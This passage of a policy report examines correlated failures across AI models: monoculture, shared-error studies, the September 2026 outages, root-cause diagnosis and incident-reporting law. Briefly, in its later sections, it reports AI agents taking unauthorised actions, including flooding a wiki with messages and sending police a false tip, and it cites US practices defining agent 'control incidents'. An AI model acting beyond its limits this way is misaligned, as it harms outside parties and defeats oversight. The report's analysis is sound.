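With independent failures, ρ is 0 and the variance is 0.39. With the shared fault, the probability that two given operators both fail is about 0.0023, compared with 0.0004 if they were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1−p) gives a ρ of about 0.1. The term in square brackets is then 2.9, so the variance almost triples, to 1.1. The effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of operators, so for 200 operators the same ρ would make the variance about 20 times as high as with independent failures.

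But the variance doesn't determine how often everyone fails at once. Suppose the operators had no shared fault, but the weather raised or lowered everyone's chance of failure from year to year. This could produce the same average and the same ρ. If the yearly chance followed a beta distribution, a standard choice for a probability that varies, all 20 would fail together only about once in 200 million years. So a measured correlation is not enough to estimate the worst case. The registers are also needed to find out whether a single fault can reach every operator.

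### What a second model buys

An operator can run a second AI model alongside the first to guard against failures. If each model fails on 5% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If the failures are correlated, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1−p), where p is each model's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For ρ = 0.5, that is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. The second model then roughly halves the failure rate, rather than reducing it 20-fold as it would if failures were independent.

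The operator gets even that benefit only if it notices when the models disagree. In this example exactly one model fails on about 4.75% of cases, and staff who compare the outputs can see that something is wrong, but not which model to believe. They may also notice if both models are wrong in different ways. The most dangerous cases are when both give the same wrong answer, because the agreement looks like confirmation.

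Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models built from the same components. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can leave people worse off overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. Others have found benefits. Peng and Garg argue that when employers share a model, about as many people find work as when they use different models, and the applicants who get offers have more employers to choose from.

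Using different models may not be enough to avoid a monoculture if developers trained them on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines this mathematically. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If a model gets a case wrong because of that randomness, at least one of several further runs will probably get it right. But if the data lack the examples needed to learn the case, all the runs are likely to fail on it.

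Suppose one loan applicant in a thousand belongs to a group that a model can learn to recognise as creditworthy only from past examples. A random sample of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group. Every model that a bank trains on that sample may then reject the group's members. With 5,000 past loans, the chance falls to 0.7%. The bank can correct this kind of error by using more data or different data, but training another model on the old data adds little.

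### How often different models make the same mistakes

Large language models learn from much the same public text, so their errors could be correlated even when competing companies develop them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

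Two models that err independently can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all mistaken answers and the other two attract 12.5% each, the models will still agree on 59% of their joint errors. Why two models give the same wrong answer makes no difference to a patient or a borrower, but it matters to whoever has to prevent the error, because changing suppliers won't help much if the question itself misleads every model.

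Some of the agreement does come from the models. In the larger collection, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. A regulator that found such a pair would have good reason to ask the companies about it, though the agreement doesn't prove a common origin. Comparing errors could therefore reveal dependencies that suppliers had left out of a register.

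Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers all used the same model for the same job, they would choose the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' rankings were random and unrelated. Some of that 20% may have been rightly rejected, since competent employers would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

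*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares predictions of real events, which are closer than multiple-choice tests to the demand forecasts in the forecasting case. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different companies, each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The error on each question was the predicted probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across the three pairs of models, the correlations between these errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

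The models' training data might have included some of the outcomes. To test for this, the study removed the questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right, about 27% of the total. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. Both figures are several times higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 that the study cites as typical of human forecasters.

These correlations probably overstate how far the models share flaws. Two forecasters who gave every event a 40% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on which events happened. Some of the measured correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, and newer models have since replaced all three models.

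Correlated outputs cause correlated decisions only if people act on them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this effect in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers afterwards, but their movement towards the truth explained the change. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it measured. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, and a tired operator on a night shift may rely on a model more than they do.

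*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that, in a trading experiment, capable models from different suppliers were more alike than weak models from the same supplier. Seven models each traded in 64 artificial market situations. To measure similarity, the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared the rest. A pair's average capability explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs, while sharing a supplier had no significant effect.

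This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on accuracy but not on companies. Their larger study deserves more weight on companies, because the smaller study's seven models form only 21 pairs. Those models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only about three pairs could share a company, which is too few to rule out an effect.

The same paper uses the variance formula to show how much diversification can achieve. Dividing the formula by n² gives the variance of the models' average instead of their total. One part of this variance shrinks as n grows, while the other, ρ times the variance of a single model, stays the same. In the trading experiment, the constant part was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021, and adding more models of the same kinds could not remove it.

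When traders in the simulated markets had accurate information, their agreement moved prices towards the true value. Every trader then received comments claiming that the stock was worth 25 to 30% less than its stated value. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the level in a market of random traders. A shared source of information can thus be a common cause of failure even when every model works as designed.

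### Why these figures do not fit the formula

ρ is the correlation between two systems' failures on the operator's own task. The figures from these studies, such as 0.6 and 0.77, measure other quantities, so using them as ρ would be a mistake.

| Published figure | Why it cannot serve as ρ |
|---|---|
| 60% agreement on wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and does not show how often that happens |
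| Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | They compare errors in probabilities, which include the unpredictability of the events |
| Correlated trades (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*) | The trades left after the adjustment are not necessarily mistakes |

The 60% figure, for example, is compatible with models failing independently. Two models that each fail on 5% of cases, with ρ at 0, are both wrong on 0.25% of cases, and they could still give the same wrong answer in 60% of those. The studies also cover wrong answers, not service interruptions. Two models with unrelated errors will stop together if they run in the same data centre and it loses power.

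An operator can estimate ρ by running both models on its own past cases. Suppose each model misses the true demand by more than 5% in 500 of 10,000 past hours. If both miss in the same hour 25 times, the failures look independent. If that happens 260 times, ρ is about 0.5. The estimate is least reliable for the rare conditions that matter most, because 10,000 hours is little more than a year and may include only one severe storm.

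### When a second supplier still helps

Operators still have reason to use a second supplier, despite the studies of correlated errors. It protects against an outage, a withdrawal such as that of Fable 5, or a bad update, as long as the two suppliers don't share whatever fails. In the forecasting case, a model from another developer would not have received the faulty update, but a second vendor whose software used the same provider's model would have repeated the error. Staff can switch to the alternative during an incident only if the operator has installed and tested it beforehand.

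A less accurate second model can be the better choice if it tends to fail on different cases from the main model. Suppose the main model fails on 5% of cases, and an equally accurate alternative has a ρ of 0.5 with it. Both would fail on 2.6% of cases. With an alternative that fails on 8% of cases but has a ρof only 0.1, both would fail on about 1%. For forecasting electricity demand, that alternative might be a conventional statistical program, which would make more mistakes than a leading AI model but would be less likely to make them in the same hours.

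Buyers can't inspect the inside of most commercial models, so they need another way to judge how different two models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes one that needs only the text the models produce. A program compresses two models' answers separately and then together. If the combined file is hardly larger than one of the separate files, the texts share many patterns. The researchers corrected this measure for the mix of characters in each text, since two models can use similar characters in quite different sequences.

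They applied it to the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested whether it predicted shared errors on ten separate sets of questions. To measure shared errors, they estimated chance agreement for each pair from the other 36 models, which accounts for tempting wrong answers better than assuming random choice. Among the 703 pairs of models, those with more different patterns shared fewer errors on all ten sets. The fifth of pairs with the most different patterns had a shared-error score of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

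After the researchers allowed for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was only −0.216. A correlation this weak can help narrow down a list of candidates, but it can't certify two models as independent. Without the compression measure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors, so two models that express different ideas on open questions may still fail on the same cases.

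Shared errors make one model less useful as a judge of another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. Reid and colleagues describe "monoculture collapse" within a single organisation, in which agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. A checking agent built on the same model may therefore give little protection.

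Splitting a sector between suppliers makes large failures rarer but smaller ones more frequent. Suppose ten of the 20 operators use one model and ten use another, and each model has an independent shared fault with a probability of 0.002 a year. A group of ten then fails about once in 250 years, twice as often as all 20 would if they shared one model, but both groups fail in the same year only about once in 250,000 years. That is a good trade-off for electricity networks, because the ten unaffected operators may have power to spare. But each operator choosing alone has a reason to buy the most capable model, and if they all choose the same one, a single fault can again affect all 20.

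## Recognising one cause behind scattered faults

A register shows which organisations could fail together, but when reports of trouble arrive, responders still have to work out whether they are dealing with one fault or several. They can compare when each fault began, which software versions the organisations were running, which suppliers they share and what kind of errors they saw. No single comparison is conclusive, so responders also need to look for a case that the suspected common cause can't explain.

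### What to compare

Start times are easy to collect but can mislead, because a company may report when someone noticed a fault instead of when it began. During an outage on 3 September 2026, OpenAI posted its first notice at 14:58 UTC, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI later said the fault had begun at about 14:43. A fifteen-minute error is enough to put two faults in the wrong order and make a consequence look like a cause. One cause can also produce faults that start days apart if organisations install the same bad update on different days.

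Versions are more informative because they let responders compare organisations that are otherwise alike. If two hospitals use the same scan-reading program and only the one that installed the latest update has trouble, the update is a likely cause. This comparison is harder with a hosted model, because the provider can change it without the hospital installing anything.

A shared supplier is weak evidence of a common cause if almost every organisation uses it. Suppose 90% of organisations use a certain cloud company. If five organisations fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 59% chance that all five are its customers. If only 5% of organisations use the company, the chance is about three in ten million.

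Responders can use error patterns to tell apart faults that happen at the same time. For example, an overloaded server returns a different error message from one that can't find the requested page. When an AI model keeps running but gives wrong answers, responders can compare the size and direction of the errors instead.

Once responders suspect a shared component, they should look for organisations that use it and have no trouble, and for organisations that have the trouble but don't use it. The explanation for a double outage in June 2025 passes this test. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes how a Google Cloud update with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and made many Google services return errors. Several Cloudflare services failed too, because one of Cloudflare's storage products relied on outside storage that failed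 during the Google incident. Cloudflare's core network for delivering websites stayed online, so reliance on the shared storage explains why some of its services failed and others did not.

A single exception doesn't always refute an explanation, because a different version or an unrelated local fault may account for it. But responders should confirm this rather than assume it just to keep their explanation.

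### Missing a common cause and inventing one

Responders who miss a common cause treat each failure as local. The usual sign that they have missed one is that repairs don't last, or that a fault disappears in one place and turns up in another. OpenAI (2026) describes two interruptions to ChatGPT on 25 July 2026, about an hour and a half apart. An incompatible configuration update prevented an internal service from retrieving user data, and engineers reversed the update. Then a bug in the deployment system let automated software apply the update again. The engineers recognised the same fault, so they could repeat their repair instead of starting a new diagnosis.

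The opposite mistake is to attribute unrelated faults to one cause because they look alike. Two days earlier, the same OpenAI products had also failed in two waves with similar errors. OpenAI (2026) explains that, in this earlier case, an outside infrastructure provider's maintenance system had accidentally removed network routes. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic also dropped traffic, causing the second wave. A customer who saw both outages had good reason to suspect one recurring fault, but fixing the configuration would not have fixed the network.

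A supposed shared cause usually proves false when a supplier's repair helps only some of the victims, or when every exception needs a new excuse. Until then, the mistake can do harm, because an organisation may wait for a repair that won't help it or switch off a system that works. Many similar complaints can also have several causes. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how investigators looked into complaints that the company's coding tool had got worse and found several small problems instead of one large one. For example, more sessions were using a feature that summarises long conversations to save space, and repeated summaries made the model less accurate.

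### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours on 3 September. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway*, "Outages are common, but it's unusual for all three to go down at once." WIRED collected the times and the companies' statements, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds Anthropic's explanation.

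| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 (first notice) | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 (fix in place) | A routing error |

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its machines. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that the company did not name them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate. *Colossus 1* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, says that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of that Memphis site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of a second site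 there. If those lists are complete, the "partners" would have to be Anthropic and Cursor.

The times also fit, since Claude's first notice and the start of Grok's outage were seven minutes apart. The fault affected only some of Anthropic's models. The status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) list several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but not Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had a separate 22-minute fault that day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Losing one site could produce this pattern if the affected models ran mainly there. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, which would make sense if Anthropic moved work to other suppliers. Anthropic also rents capacity from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

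Memphis is therefore a plausible cause of the Claude outage, and probably the best explanation available. But Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and an "infrastructure issue" could equally have arisen in its own systems. Records of which models were running in Memphis at 13:23 would show whether Memphis was the cause.

A cause in Memphis can't easily explain ChatGPT's failure. Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site, and ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok. The errors also differed. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude's users saw messages that the service was overloaded, whereas IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) describes missing pages and failed logins. An AI system wrote both summaries, so they are weak evidence, but a routing error might produce missing pages.

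Some people on X suggested a domino effect, in which users who had lost Grok and Claude moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. Tauschek also considers this possible, and adds that programs may have made things worse by automatically retrying failed requests or sending them to another provider. A similar pattern may have occurred in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed together and Perplexity reported a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). For 3 September, the theory would also have to explain how extra traffic led to a routing error. OpenAI could test it by checking whether traffic rose before 14:43.

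Google's Gemini may not have failed. Users complained, and outside monitors recorded failed requests from about 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly when ChatGPT was unavailable, but Google's status page for Gemini listed no incident. People switching from ChatGPT might have slowed Gemini down, or a few ordinary errors might have drawn more attention than usual. Cursor's case is clearer because the company blamed its trouble on Grok and Claude, whose models it builds into its product, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor's customers therefore experienced a shared AI failure whether or not the Grok and Claude failures had a common cause.

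Chance is harder to rule out than the headlines implied. If each of the three services had one three-hour outage a week, at random times, all three would be down at once about once in 20 years. With two outages a week each, it would happen about every two and a half years, because doubling the rate for all three services makes triple overlaps eight times as frequent. Outages probably also cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, which would make overlaps more frequent still. The same three services had already failed in the same window on 2 June 2026, according to an article summarised in PulseAugur's *AI outages highlight need for multi-provider gateway architecture* (2026).

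The seven-minute gap between the Claude and Grok outages is stronger evidence of a shared cause. If each service had one outage a week, their outages would start that close together by chance only about once in 14 years. Their connection through Memphis was also public months earlier, so nobody went looking for it to explain a coincidence. There is no comparable link for ChatGPT. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare reported no outages that day, and that none of the three AI companies had linked its failure to the others'. The evidence favours at least two separate causes, one in Memphis and one at OpenAI.

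### Why operators have to pool their reports

In the invented forecasting case, every forecast is 6% too low. Suppose an operator's ordinary errors average zero, with a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 4%. A 6% miss is then 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary error alone will make a forecast at least that much too low about once in 15 hours, so control-room staff have no reason to raise an alarm.

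Averaging the errors of all 20 operators makes the fault much easier to see. If their ordinary errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 4% divided by the square root of 20, or 0.9%. An average miss of 6% is then 6.7 standard deviations, which ordinary errors would almost never produce.

But operators' errors are not fully independent, because a cold front can raise demand on several networks at once. If any two operators' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the variance of the average of n errors is:

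4² × [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

For n = 20 this gives 5.36, so the standard deviation is 2.3% and the same miss is only 2.6 standard deviations. Ordinary errors would produce an average that low about once every nine days. More operators of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand would raise the miss to only 2.7 standard deviations.

A comparison group helps far more. Suppose 20 neighbouring operators use other software but have the same weather. Subtracting their average error from the affected operators' average removes the error that weather causes in both groups.

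| Errors that responders compare | Size of the 6% miss if ordinary errors are independent | Size if they correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.5 |
| One vendor's eight operators | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| All 20 operators | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| All 20, minus the average of 20 neighbours with other software | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Using a comparison group more than doubles the signal when errors are correlated, but slightly weakens it when they are independent, because the group adds errors of its own.

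Responders also have to choose how large a miss should trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more faults undetected. For the 20 correlated operators without a comparison group, an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off falsely about every two days. An alarm set at three would go off falsely about once a month, but it would fail to detect a 6% fault in roughly two-thirds of hours, because ordinary errors would often hide part of the fault. With the comparison group, an alarm set at three standard deviations would detect the fault in more than 99% of hours.

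No single party in the forecasting case has all the data for this calculation. The provider can see the forecasts from its hosted model but not the true demand. Each operator can see its own demand, and a national regulator can collect figures only from the operators in its own country. The parties could pool a short record for each hour: the forecast, the true demand, the model version and the time in UTC. The American operators' records would be especially useful, because European weather can't explain the errors in their forecasts.

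Pooling would also help to identify the cause. Fourteen of the 20 operators use the provider's servers, but the other six run fixed copies elsewhere and have the same error, so a server fault can't explain it. The version records would show that the hosted model and the copies had received the same update.

### Grouping incidents by root cause

DORA already requires financial firms to look for one cause behind repeated incidents. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which supplements DORA, incidents that are not major individually count together as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, have occurred at least twice within six months, and collectively meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for such patterns every month.

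A bank that relied on OpenAI's services in July 2026 would have needed OpenAI's own explanation to know which faults shared a cause. The same configuration update caused both interruptions on 25 July, but not the network failure on 23 July. The bank couldn't have learned this by counting entries on OpenAI's status page. Arkolith's *OpenAI Outage Puts Codex Reliability on Trial* describes two incidents in the company's log for 25 July and another that began later that day.

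However, the rule applies only to incidents at one firm. If a faulty model caused one small incident at each of 20 banks, no bank would have repeated incidents to group, and possibly none would have a major one. A regulator could group the 20 incidents itself only if every bank reported its incident and named the model. Banks that knew their vendor but not the model might each describe the same fault differently.

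### What public databases can detect

Unlike a bank's or a regulator's records, public databases collect incidents across sectors and countries. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers public reports of harm or near harm involving AI. People submit the reports, many of them news articles, and editors group those about the same event. Researchers can search for incidents that involve the same developer. The OECD's incident monitor also relies on news coverage, but software does much of the sorting and writing.

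Both can reveal patterns in harm that has already become public, but they are much less useful for detecting a quiet fault while it is happening. No journalist would know about the forecasting case at 09:00, and news articles seldom give the model version or the exact time an error began. A database also can't show how often a model fails, because it doesn't record the uses that went well.

Even widely reported failures can be hard to count, because it is unclear when an outage amounts to an incident, as two of the monitor's entries on global ChatGPT outages show. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) labels an outage on 19 July 2026 an AI incident. It mentions little more than 250 complaints but gives disruption to critical infrastructure as one reason for the label. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, which gives no date for its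 outage, rejects that reasoning, stating that ChatGPT is not critical infrastructure. It first concludes that the outage was not an incident, then contradicts itself, and finally repeats dozens of times that the outage would be an incident only if it caused harm. Unlike the first entry, it has no severity label.

An AI system wrote both explanations, and a better system might have avoided the contradiction. It would still have had to judge how serious it is to lose a chatbot, which is an inconvenience for most people but could be serious for a hospital that has built it into its work. Laws that require organisations to report incidents also have to set out which ones are serious enough to report.

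The monitor took a different approach to 3 September in *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (OECD, 2026), which treats the disruption of an AI service used by thousands of people as harm in itself, without reference to critical infrastructure. The entry records the disruptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as one incident and lists them as confirmed by the companies, although Google had not confirmed one for Gemini. It names no cause, so a researcher using it to count failures with a shared cause would have to consult the companies' separate explanations.

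## Reporting the failure to those who need to know

Responders can group scattered faults only if the people who notice them report them. In a shared AI failure, the provider has to warn the operators that use its model, and the organisations involved have to inform the authorities. It also helps operators to ask each other what they are seeing. These messages have different purposes, so one report can't serve them all.

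### What the first message has to contain

A provider should warn operators before it has found the cause of a failure, so that they can protect their services. For example, an electricity network operator who learns that the model's forecasts may be too low can buy extra power or switch to a fallback without knowing why the model is wrong. The first message should give the symptom, the time it began, the versions affected, and whether the model has stopped or is giving wrong answers. It should also include what operators can safely do in the meantime and when they will hear more.

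In the invented forecasting case, the provider could write: "Since about 09:00 UTC, demand forecasts from our latest version may be too low. We don't yet know why, or whether fixed copies are affected. Please check forecasts against actual demand. We will send the next message at 14:30." Guessing at the cause at this stage could do harm. If the provider blamed its own servers, for example, the six operators with fixed copies would think they were safe.

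The warning usually has to pass through a vendor, because the provider may not know who the operators are. Whether it reaches them depends largely on contracts. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the authorities, but this duty doesn't require them to tell their customers. DORA requires banks' contracts for critical services to oblige the supplier to give notice of developments that could materially affect the service. An electricity network has to negotiate such a clause itself. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents wanted stronger contract terms on notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

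Organisations report to an authority so that it can compare their accounts, warn others and use its legal powers if necessary. The first report should list the service affected, the start time, the supplier, the model and its version. It should also include how many people and countries are affected and whether anyone suspects an attack. The form has to accept "unknown" as an answer, or people will delay the report until they can complete it.

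Operators can often find out sooner by asking their peers. A control room might write to others in its sector: "Our forecasts have been about 6% low since 09:00 UTC. Is anyone else seeing this?" Operators can ask this before they have diagnosed the problem, and a few replies that mention the same software would justify a call to the vendor. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish such exchanges from formal reports. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while a formal report goes to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria.

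### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the law concerns reports to authorities. In the table, "frontier models" means the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably without effect until December 2027 |
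| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | A voluntary commitment |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Operators in sectors such as energy and health to a national cyber authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after that | Yes, where national law has put it into effect |
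| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it; an update 72 hours later; final report a month after the update | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
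| US rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law on cyber incidents | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No, expected in early 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets the most detailed deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but it probably doesn't bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Those sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

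The official text in the European Commission's *Article 73* places the article in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which was postponed. Until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so a duty on providers of high-risk systems binds no one. This is an inference from the Act's structure, and a regulator could read it differently. The Omnibus also postponed a related duty in Section 3, which requires operators to tell the system's provider immediately about a serious incident.

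When Article 73 takes effect, it will mostly apply to vendors. Under the Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which is often not the company that developed the model inside it. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day deadline runs from when the provider or operator learns of the incident, even if the cause is still unknown.

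The vendor must report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred. If the place is unknown, the operator's business address would determine the country under draft guidance from the Commission, according to the law firm Freshfields. A vendor with customers in three EU countries might therefore send three reports about one fault.

The same draft would also divide the information by type of harm. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, such as NIS2's for critical infrastructure, Article 73 would cover only violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. Companies would report everything else under the sector's rules. This would spare them some duplicate work, but a cyber authority might learn of a model's failure in a power network while an AI authority learned of the same model's discrimination against job applicants.

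Article 55 already binds providers of general-purpose models whose capabilities the Act classes as a systemic risk. The Omnibus did not change this duty, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. The article gives no number of days, so the deadlines in the table come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply.

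OpenAI has already used this channel for an event that may not have required a report. Its agents had filled a dormant German wiki with their own messages, and in September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about the episode. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped, and under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis writes for a training company and doesn't know OpenAI's reasons, and the Commission hasn't said when the report arrived or under which provision. The case shows that a company may report more than it must, but OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

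In the United States, the rule under CIRCIA would require reports from far more organisations than the laws on frontier models do. It was still under government review on 1 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A company would not have to report to CISA if it had already given another federal agency substantially similar information and the two agencies had an agreement to share it. That would reduce duplicate reports to US agencies, but not to governments in different countries.

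### The October 2026 US practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that involve AI agents in training or evaluation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set for it. It defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. More generally, a near miss is any event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

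Three of the practices concern reporting. As the National Law Review summarises them, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. Developers should file the reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the National Security Agency about the incident or near miss. These voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as any damage to computers. Developers should also inform the public where necessary.

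A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices address the wrong audience. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Some also learned of the incidents late. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Many organisations delete their computer logs after 90 days, so their evidence may be gone before a warning arrives.

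Mitiga has a commercial interest in advising such organisations, and the criticism is only partly fair. NIST, NSA and CISA do tell developers to notify victims and to open channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices give a hospital or bank little guidance on what to do after it receives a notice.

The definition is a bigger limitation for shared AI failures. The faulty forecasting model gets the answer wrong but takes no unauthorised action, so its failure is not a control incident. The agencies also left a common severity score for future work, so two companies could follow the same practices and still disagree about which incidents are serious.

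### The forecasting case, hour by hour

To see how the duties would work together, suppose that each of the five countries has four of the 20 operators in the invented forecasting case. All 20 cover the missing power from reserves, and no customer loses supply.

| Time (UTC) | What happens | Does a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The update makes every forecast 6% too low, but nobody has noticed | No |
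| 11:30 | One German and one Polish operator complain to different vendors | No |
| 13:00 | All three vendors have complaints and ask the provider about the update | No |
| 13:30 | The provider warns the three vendors | No, though its contracts may |
| 14:00 | The vendors warn all 20 operators | No, though their contracts may |
| 14:00 next day | Early warnings fall due under NIS2 | Only if an EU operator considers the incident significant |
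| 14:00 two days later | The fuller NIS2 notifications fall due | As above |
| About a month later | Final NIS2 reports fall due, with the likely cause | As above |

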